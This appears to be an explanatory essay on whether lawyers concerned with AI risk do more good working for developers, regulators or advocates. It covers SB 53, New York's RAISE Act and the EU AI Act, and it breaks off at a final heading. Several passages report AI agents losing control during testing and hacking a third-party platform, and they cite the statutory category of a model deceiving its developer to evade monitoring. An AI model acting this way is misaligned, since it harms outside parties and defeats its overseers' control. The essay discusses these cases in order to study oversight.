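# Whether safety-motivated lawyers should work for AI developers, regulators or advocates

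## The three employers and the rules every lawyer brings to them

Lawyers who want to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) work in three main kinds of job. Some advise developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some work for regulators, which here means any public body that writes or enforces rules on developers, including a state attorney general's office. Others are advocates, who work outside both companies and government and press for safety through lawsuits, court briefs, petitions or legislative work. The question for a lawyer who takes severe AI risk seriously is where their career would reduce it most.

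California, New York and Illinois now define "catastrophic risk" in law as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

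### The laws that create the work

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it the first law of its kind in the country (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York and Illinois followed with acts that repeat much of its wording. All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The central duty is to publish and follow a safety framework describing how the developer will test for and limit severe risks from its models.

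The state entries below follow the wording in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois penalties come from the bill the Illinois Senate passed. The European material comes from the 2024 AI Act and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends it. The executive order appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

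| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Enforcer | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on large ones | Publish and obey a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
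| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney General; state emergency management agency | Up to $1 million, then $3 million (Senate-passed text) | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Makers of general-purpose models; makers and users of high-risk AI systems | Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | For these models, the European Commission through its AI Office | For these models, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | Model duties from August 2025; amendment in force 27 July 2026; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
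| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer; the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify | None compulsory; developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | None | None | Signed 2 June 2026; framework due within 60 days |

The American penalties are small for the companies that would pay them. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, although a single episode could involve several violations. Legislators had cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold has duties under these acts but does not face the attorney general's fines.

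In Europe, the amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Under the official text, these new powers apply to AI systems, although some guides, including *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describe them as powers over model providers. The Commission's authority over the models themselves comes from separate articles of the 2024 Act. A lawyer in Brussels or in a developer's legal department would need to know which set of powers an official was using.

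### A week in a developer's legal department

In-house counsel are lawyers whose client is the company that employs them. The general counsel heads the legal department. Much of the department's work is the same as at any technology company, such as contracts, employment and copyright, but the new statutes prescribe a good part of what happens before a model release.

Suppose a large developer plans to release a new model on Friday. SB 53 requires it to publish a transparency report before or with the model, so counsel spends the early part of the week with the testing teams, checking the summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the account of how far outside evaluators took part. Counsel also compares the published safety framework with what the company did, because failing to comply with its own framework is itself a violation. If the framework requires a test that the team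 skipped, counsel can advise either running the test and moving the release date or changing the framework. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so on a plain reading the new text could come out after the model does. Choosing between these two pieces of advice is the kind of work that draws safety-minded lawyers to the job.

The report's wording needs the same care. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the ban does not cover statements made reasonably and in good faith. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. Counsel usually decides how much to redact.

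Safety incidents can happen outside release week. Three of the four events that count as a "critical safety incident" involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. When engineers bring counsel a log that might fit, someone has to decide quickly whether the increase in risk is material. New York's 72-hour deadline can start to run once the company has enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

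A lawyer's influence beyond compliance depends on rank. According to *Should you go to law school in the US*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, senior in-house lawyers at firms like DeepMind often take part in strategic decisions and may represent policy or governance teams to top executives. A junior lawyer is more likely to see a decision after others have framed it.

### A week in a regulator's office

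New York's new office can make rules under the RAISE Act, and the legislature suggested rules on information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and delivery of safety frameworks to the office. A government lawyer drafting such a rule first checks the limits of that power. An extra reporting duty, for example, requires a finding that it will help safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. The lawyer then defines the terms precisely enough that a developer's counsel cannot use them to avoid the rule, and builds a record to defend it in court. Large developers pay the office's running costs in proportional shares, so the office depends less on the state's general budget than many agencies do.

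Drafting an information demand is closer to litigation. Under the EU amendment, the AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. Either way, the official must give the legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A company may decline a simple request, but if it answers, it risks a fine for incorrect or misleading information. Under a formal decision, it can also be fined for an incomplete answer and made to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day until it complies, but it can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. So the lawyer has to guess whether the company will cooperate, and whether a court challenge would take more time than a simple request.

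If the answers suggest a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before ruling against it. The company may offer binding commitments instead, and lawyers on both sides then negotiate the terms. In the American states, the attorney general's staff decide whether to sue and, if they do, must persuade a judge of how severe the violation was.

AI safety is a small part of public legal work. 80,000 Hours counts nearly 42,000 practising lawyers in the US federal government as of September 2021, and its examples include Consumer Financial Protection Bureau staff who both write regulations and bring lawsuits over the use of AI in consumer lending. For frontier models, Executive Order 14409 gives federal lawyers a voluntary framework to negotiate but creates no new violation for them to prosecute. It also bars officials from reading its section on frontier models as authority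 for a mandatory licence. So in the United States, state attorneys general currently hold the power to punish a breach of a safety framework.

### A week as an outside advocate

These statutes give advocates few openings. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and the New York act and the Senate-passed Illinois text both disclaim any private right to sue over violations. An advocate who notices a missing test in a release report can write to the attorney general or look for a claim under other law, such as negligence or consumer protection, which the new acts leave in place.

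Whistleblower cases are the main exception. Say a developer has fired a safety researcher who warned the California attorney general about a dangerous model. An advocate preparing the complaint works through SB 53's conditions:

- The client's job must involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, the Assembly analysis notes.
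- The client must have gone to a listed recipient: the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on the list.
- The client must have had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company had broken the act.

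Once the employee shows that the warning more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. A winning plaintiff can recover attorney's fees, so an advocate can afford to represent someone who has just lost their salary.

In other weeks the advocate writes an amicus brief, a written argument to a court from someone who is not a party to the case. If an attorney general sued over a misleading safety claim, an advocate might explain to the judges how developers test models and what a reasonable reader would take the claim to mean. Filing a brief does not give the advocate the right to call witnesses or settle the case, and the brief's influence depends on whether the judges find something in it that the parties left out.

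Advocates also help write the statutes. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it, according to the Assembly analysis. Some organisations fall somewhere between advocacy and neutral advice. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, serves policymakers, industry and civil society. Lawyers also move between these kinds of employer. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* lists former fellows now at the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute, the US government and leading AI companies.

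It makes sense to count lawyers at private firms with their clients, rather than treat the firms as a fourth kind of employer, because these lawyers' effect on AI risk depends on who hires them. 80,000 Hours reports that a large share of US lawyers, especially graduates of the top schools, work in big firms that arrange corporate deals or defend large companies. When Illinois passed its act, Latham & Watkins, a large international firm, published an alert on what developers should consider when building their compliance programmes. A litigator at another firm might represent the fired researcher.

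### Four duties that come with the licence

Lawyers in all three jobs have professional duties that engineers and policy analysts do not have. Each US state sets its own conduct rules, adapting them from the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Four of the duties matter most here.

*Loyalty* means putting the client's interests ahead of the lawyer's own and those of outsiders. In-house counsel's client is the company, not its chief executive or the public. An advocate's client may be a single employee, who is entitled to accept a settlement even if a trial would do more for the cause.

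*Confidentiality* forbids a lawyer from revealing information about the client's matters without the client's consent. The duty continues after the lawyer leaves the job. The exceptions, including one for preventing death or serious injury, are narrow and vary by state.

*Zealous advocacy* is the duty to pursue the client's lawful aims with commitment, whatever the lawyer thinks of them. A company's lawyer who would prefer a later release must still help the company carry out a lawful release well, or withdraw.

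Conflict-of-interest rules generally bar a lawyer from acting against a current client, or against a former client in the same or a closely related matter, unless the affected clients consent. A lawyer's first job can therefore rule out some of the work in a later one.

### Where the disagreements lie

People who agree about the danger still disagree about where a lawyer should work. They disagree partly about whether those duties let a developer's lawyer put safety first when it matters, or amount to a promise in advance not to. They also disagree about how companies behave. The lawyer who finds the missing test may get the release delayed, or may end up supplying symbolic compliance, meaning policies and paperwork that look like obedience to a law but don't change the conduct it targets.

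Developers hire officials from the agencies that supervise them, and people disagree about whether this revolving door makes officials more lenient towards a future employer or keener to show their skill. Conflict rules affect the order in which a lawyer should take jobs, because experience from one post is worth less if it disqualifies the lawyer from the next. The choice also depends on how replaceable the lawyer is, meaning how well the person hired instead would do the work. A well-known developer with many applicants may lose little when one careful lawyer goes elsewhere, unless the other applicants care less about safety.

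## The case for working inside an AI developer

In-house counsel at an AI developer can see evidence that an advocate reading the company's published safety report can't, including the underlying test results, the engineers' arguments about them and passages cut from the report. They can also give advice while the decision is still open, and may draft the safety framework, which an attorney general can later enforce against the company. What they learn about how companies build and release models will be useful in almost any later job.

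*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a career review by 80,000 Hours (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), makes a general version of this argument. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated", but it argues that some jobs at developers are probably among the best anywhere for reducing catastrophic risk, because the people in them have more information, stronger models and direct contact with the teams whose processes they are trying to improve. The jobs it lists are in technical safety research, information security, some governance research and advocacy, and the design of company policies for releasing models safely. It doesn't name legal jobs, although a lawyer who drafts a safety framework is doing the last kind of work.

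A footnote to the review discloses a link between its publisher, 80,000 Hours, and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The review is cautious about these companies and tells readers to avoid most jobs there unless they trust the leadership. But it also cites an outside ranking that put Anthropic first for avoiding extreme risks, and the link is relevant when weighing that kind of judgement.

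Good drafting at one company can affect others. 80,000 Hours believes Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", an early safety framework, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own within about a year. Those documents were voluntary, but under the new state laws a well-drafted clause also has legal force.

The reviewers advise that wanting to change a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job there. This advice matters more for lawyers than for engineers, because lawyers have most of their effect through other people's decisions. But executives ask lawyers for advice as part of the job, whereas an engineer who objects to a release is usually volunteering an opinion.

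### Partner and guardian

In *The Inside Counsel Revolution*, Heineman (2016), a former general counsel of General Electric, argues that a general counsel should be a partner to the board and the business leaders, and ultimately the guardian of the corporation. As a partner, the lawyer helps to close deals and launch products, and as guardian delays decisions until someone has gathered the facts and occasionally says no. Heineman thinks each role depends on the other, because executives listen to warnings from someone who has helped them before, and they soon stop inviting a lawyer to meetings if that lawyer objects to everything.

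Flat refusals are a small part of the guardian's work. *Caught in the Middle* (Heineman, 2007) describes many of the questions that reached the general counsel as grey. Heineman would set out several lawful options with different legal, ethical and reputational risks, then recommend one. If a developer's team has skipped a test, for example, a lawyer could suggest launching to a few customers first, as a compromise between releasing on time and waiting.

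Heineman wants counsel to ask whether an action is right as well as legal, and to consider its effects on outsiders. But counsel acting as a guardian still protects the corporation. The company's interests overlap with the public's when a disaster would also ruin the company. They diverge when a release brings a large profit and a small chance of catastrophe, because most of the people who would be harmed own no shares.

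### One release, step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and wants to release it in three months.

Counsel's first chance to affect this release came earlier, with the wording of the framework. An attorney general can check whether a company kept a promise not to release any model until an outside evaluator has tested its hacking ability, but can check very little if the company says only that it "considers outside evaluation where appropriate." A lawyer thinking only about penalties would prefer the vaguer text because it is harder to break. Safety-minded counsel must still explain the added legal risk of the firm wording to the client, but can recommend it because engineers can follow it and regulators will have more reason to trust it.

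Developers may be tempted to decide that a safety test doesn't apply to a new model. OpenAI has had an internal deployment safety board that reviews models before release. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and she made sure the model went to the board anyway, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*. If Murati's testimony is right, the model was about to skip a safety check because of the lawyers' supposed approval, and a straight answer from one of them helped to prevent that. The outcome also depended on an executive who thought to ask and was senior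 enough to act on the answer.

Lawyers can also affect how much outsiders learn from the tests. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. It announced on its *Partnerships* page that it and the consulting firm Accenture both expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Lawyers can help write the contracts that settle which records the evaluators may see, whom they may warn, and whether the company can end the arrangement after a bad result.

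Before a launch, counsel reviews what the company plans to tell the public, and recent legal actions give a cautious lawyer a good business reason to strike the word "safe" from a launch post if the test results don't support it. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had hidden serious risks they knew about while promoting ChatGPT, according to 王's Xinhua report *即将上市之际 OpenAI再收传票* (2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on safety incidents, according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and also asked for marketing materials. A company selling shares has another reason for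 caution, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic began presenting its planned share offering to investors on 10 November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page.

In autumn 2026 California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity risks from its models, including an incident in which its autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face, a third-party platform, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. If a developer's model broke into another company's servers during a routine task two weeks after launch, its counsel could tell engineers to keep every log, report the event even if it was unclear whether the law required it, and recommend suspending the feature in the meantime. The same lawyer could instead argue that the event fell just short of the statutory definition. Both courses may be lawful, but the lawyer's choice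 would determine how soon the state found out.

If executives want to keep the feature running, the question may go to the board, which can act only on what it is told. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Toner has since accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and sometimes lying to it outright, Fortune (2024) reported. A lawyer who prepares the board's papers could attach the original approvals so that directors needn't rely on a summary. Heineman would go further and have the general counsel regularly meet alone with the board or its audit committee. If these meetings are routine, the chief executive has less reason to see one as disloyal.

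### Four objections

**Most jobs at an AI developer speed up its work.** 80,000 Hours regards this as the main reason not to work at one. Nearly every employee helps the company build more powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe. That includes people in sales and operations, as well as a lawyer who closes a data-centre deal a month early.

The reviewers reply that jobs aimed directly at catastrophic risk contribute less to this acceleration and may even reduce it. They also see possible benefits in faster progress. A careful company in the lead might set standards for the others, and slower progress now could mean more sudden progress later, once much more computing power is available. The first part of the reply holds for someone who drafts safety frameworks. The second depends on the company being unusually responsible, and a commercial lawyer would need to believe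 that quite firmly for it to justify the job. The reply doesn't fully answer a harsher version of the objection, which is that good safety paperwork can reassure regulators and customers enough for the company to keep going.

**Legal skill also serves the company against regulators and critics.** OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas are the clearest example. Elon Musk had sued to stop the company's conversion to a for-profit structure, and Encode, the three-person advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 53, filed an amicus brief supporting some of his arguments. That August, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and Encode received one too (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

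Some of the nine requests were about Musk, such as whether he had helped to found Encode or given it money. Others went much further: OpenAI wanted the name of every funder, with amounts and dates, and all documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on the company, while the bill was still before the legislature. thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a commentary hostile to OpenAI, reproduces the full list and the company's defence.

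Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. He wrote that Encode had joined active litigation on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said subpoenas were a routine way to find out, that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate the request down, and that deputies often serve papers as a part-time job. He also maintained that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments on harmonising it with other standards.

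According to Calvin, Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff, and OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate people working on a bill that would regulate it. Encode objected and handed over nothing. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the watchdog group The Midas Project, said in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) that a question about Musk's money would have been fine. But OpenAI also demanded the group's full list of funders and everything it had on OpenAI's governance. Insurers then refused to cover the group, in at least one case because of the dispute. At least seven nonprofits reported subpoenas, and OpenAI reportedly asked one of them for its documents on two other California bills.

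Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk but is much weaker on SB 53, because OpenAI could have served its stated purpose by asking only about contacts with Musk over the bill. Field quotes a judge who was reconsidering an earlier permission after seeing how widely OpenAI was searching for evidence. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further evidence-gathering on Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and on Meta's role in it. That order did not decide whether the subpoenas to the nonprofits were proper.

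Someone who favours inside work could answer that a better lawyer would have helped here. Counsel who saw the draft could have cut the SB 53 request without harming the client's case, and spared the company a lot of bad publicity. That seems right, but there is no public sign that anyone in the legal department tried. The best-known internal critic was Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who posted that "this doesn't seem great" after Calvin went public. A company lawyer who had worked on the subpoenas could hardly have done the same, because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality. Kwon, whose answer to Murati had helped send a model to safety review, was now the executive defending the subpoenas.

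**Pay and colleagues change a person's judgement.** Some people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against these jobs for this reason. Staff tend to believe in the company's decisions, since people who don't are less likely to join or stay. Pay packages reward people for staying, and some find it hard to leave when they think they should. Until May 2024 OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. These pressures may affect lawyers more than most people, because many lawyers start their careers in debt. In its law school guide, 80,000 Hours puts tuition at some top US schools as high as $70,000 a year and warns that loans can push graduates towards high-paying corporate work.

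The suggested protections are savings, friends outside the company, regular contact with other people who work on AI risk, and a real willingness to quit. Heineman asks for the same willingness, even at the cost of millions of dollars in stock options, according to Delaware Litigation's *In-House Counsel as CEO's Partner* (2016). Savings and outside friends probably help, but the job may change the judgement of the person who has to decide whether to leave. It would therefore be wise for lawyers to write down, before starting, what would count as a reason to resign, and to give a copy to someone who doesn't work there.

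**The lawyer can be overruled.** John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, has argued that inside lawyers will ultimately fail as guardians because business leaders can pressure and punish them. Heineman accepts that many have failed, and describes three kinds of company. If the chief executive and the board are both good, a brave lawyer can do the job. If only the board is good, the lawyer can go to the directors, who may be able to protect the lawyer's reputation and finances if the relationship with the chief executive breaks down. If both are bad, the lawyer may have to resign. He anticipates Coffee's objection that the first two cases assume the problem away, and answers that they identify what companies need to fix.

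OpenAI's history is a problem for the middle case. Its board fired Altman, a chief executive it distrusted, in autumn 2023. Employees threatened to leave en masse, Altman returned, and only one of the four directors who had fired him kept a seat, according to Fortune. A general counsel who had relied on that board for protection would have lost that protection within days. Heineman's argument rests largely on experience at General Electric. The studies of whether company lawyers change company conduct are a better test of it than one career. Job applicants would benefit from finding out who can dismiss the general counsel and who can dismiss the directors.

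### Which legal posts touch safety

The case is strongest for lawyers who write the promises in a developer's safety framework or decide what it reports about incidents. Applicants should get those duties in writing, because 80,000 Hours has heard of developers suggesting that people who applied for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles instead.

Regulatory counsel answer demands such as the one the Alabama Attorney General (2026) sent to OpenAI's general counsel in a deceptive-trade-practices investigation. A full and accurate answer helps the state investigate, while a skilfully narrow one can delay it for months, so the value of the role depends heavily on how the company wants to deal with its regulators.

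Commercial counsel mostly help the company grow, though the job can lead to a more useful one. Anthropic's new general counsel, appointed in August 2026 (Law360, *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel*), previously led its global commercial legal work (杨, *Anthropic加速IPO筹备*). But 80,000 Hours is wary of taking a somewhat harmful job for the sake of influence later, because people can use that reasoning to excuse almost anything.

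Litigation defence usually has less to do with safety. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes a copyright case in which the company has fought a demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. That work raises questions about privacy, but has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. A litigation job is also the most likely to involve a lawyer in something like the Encode subpoenas.

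Lobbying could do more good or more harm than any of the other posts, because it affects the rules for every developer. While SB 53 was under negotiation, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's AI code of practice. Calvin told Goldman that this could have exempted the largest developers from key requirements. Anthropic, which had supported the bill, named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer in August 2026 (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). Cuéllar had helped to advance SB 53, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic任命前白宫官员应对特朗普AI监管挑战* (2026). 80,000 Hours thinks that developers' governance staff often do useful work, but sees a conflict of interest in companies helping to write the rules for themselves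 and their competitors. A lawyer considering a lobbying post can at least read the letters the company sent about the last bill.

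## The case for working in government

People who favour government work point out that an in-house lawyer can improve only one company's releases, and only if its executives listen, while a state rule covers every developer above the threshold, whether or not its executives would have taken good advice. They add that officials can demand documents a company would rather keep private, and can ask a court to punish a company for breaking its published promises. 80,000 Hours lists litigation for a government enforcement agency among the promising ways to practise law, because a single lawyer there can shape public policy or the incentives of private companies.

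Very few people write the definitions that the whole industry must follow. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) list choices California faces in implementing SB 53, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed a safety framework must be, and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. One of the thirteen authors, Michael Chen, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives those reports.

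Public offices also struggle to fill posts, partly because developers pay more. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) cites a November report in which 75% of state respondents called understaffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. The report came from an association of chief information officers, who mainly manage their states' own use of technology, so it is only indirect evidence about enforcement teams.

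### One violation, from first report to court

Suppose again that a developer's model breaks into another company's servers two weeks after launch, but this time the lawyer works for the state of California.

The developer sends its report to the Office of Emergency Services. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, the report must explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, describe it in a short and plain statement, and disclose any link to internal use of the model. The deadline is usually 15 days, but it is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the hacked company may report before the developer does, and the developer's staff can write to the attorney general.

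State lawyers then have to decide whether the report justifies an investigation and who else should see it. They may share it with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Sending it to federal specialists early might bring expert help, but it also gives more people a description of a weakness that hasn't been fixed. If the developer's counsel has decided that the event fell just short of the definition of a reportable incident, the state receives no report and depends on the victim, an employee or a journalist to bring it to light.

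Once an investigation begins, the lawyer has to choose how much to demand. A subpoena for every document about the incident can lead to weeks of argument over its scope, but a request for one server's logs will produce only those logs. A sensible first demand might cover the incident logs, the unredacted safety framework and a list of similar events.

California's investigation of OpenAI shows how a company can frustrate this stage. According to the state's complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 autonomous AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days in July 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. The state alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog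 posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It also says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

At that point a state lawyer can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, or sue on the existing evidence and seek the rest through the lawsuit. Enforcing the subpoena would give the state more evidence before it commits to a theory of the case, but suing gets the allegations before a judge and the public sooner. Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. According to the complaint, OpenAI had by then told investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

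OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson said that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The spokesperson also said that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on either account.

The investigators must then decide which duty, if any, the company broke. In the imagined case, the obvious charge is failure to report, but SB 53's definitions make that difficult. If the break-in injured nobody and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe, the only definition that could still apply is the one about a model deceiving its own developer. The state would need logs showing the deception, and probably an expert to explain why it materially increased catastrophic risk. A breach of the safety framework could be much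 easier to prove. If the company had promised to keep hacking tests off the internet, the lawyer would need the promise and the network records. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives an even simpler example of a violation, failing to publish or update the framework.

In settlement talks, changes to the company's conduct are probably worth more than money. SB 53's fines are small for a large developer, so a state lawyer might accept a lower payment in return for isolated test machines and regular access for an outside inspector. Bonta had already sought such changes at OpenAI. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding deal that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta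 investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarising reporting by Politico. The deal did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, so a lawyer drafting the next agreement would want to settle what the committee must see, whom it can overrule, and how the state will find out if it doesn't meet.

If talks fail, the lawyer has to choose which law to sue under. Bonta's suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000, though other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum. But the state is also asking for orders making OpenAI stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return any money it obtained improperly. An order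 to change how the company runs its tests would matter far more for safety than the fine.

Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53, and by late November 2026, almost eleven months after the act took effect, there was no sign of any public enforcement action under it. One plausible reason is that the act's definitions fit the Hugging Face attack badly, since the attack took place during a cybersecurity evaluation and there are no reports of injuries. Another is that much of the work under the act is still not public. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the first annual reports on safety incidents and employee tips are due only from January 2027, in anonymised and aggregated form. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports the Office of Emergency Services has received.

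States have been quicker to use older laws. On 14 October 2026 eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. They alleged that it had broken laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from the company about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). For now, a lawyer who joins one of these offices will probably use consumer protection law at least as often as the new safety statutes.

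### How a federal letter took two models offline

Federal officials have no equivalent of SB 53, but in June 2026 they acted faster than any state has. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. Such a letter privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for something it may previously have done without one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to make them available to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The company switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

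The legal basis for the directive to Anthropic was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets the Commerce Department require a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used letters imposing this requirement to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Anthropic said the government was concerned about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models.

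The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It was unclear why officials had changed their minds, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

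This is good evidence that government has powers nobody else has. An in-house lawyer who wanted the same two models withdrawn would have had to persuade the chief executive, and an advocate would have needed a court order. It is weaker evidence that the power makes AI safer. Because officials didn't say what risk they had found or what fixed it, other developers couldn't learn which tests to run. A safety-minded lawyer in the department could have helped months earlier by drafting a standard for when such a letter is justified and what a company must do to have it withdrawn. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, officials may be left with only private, one-off orders.

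### When the client's policy is fewer rules

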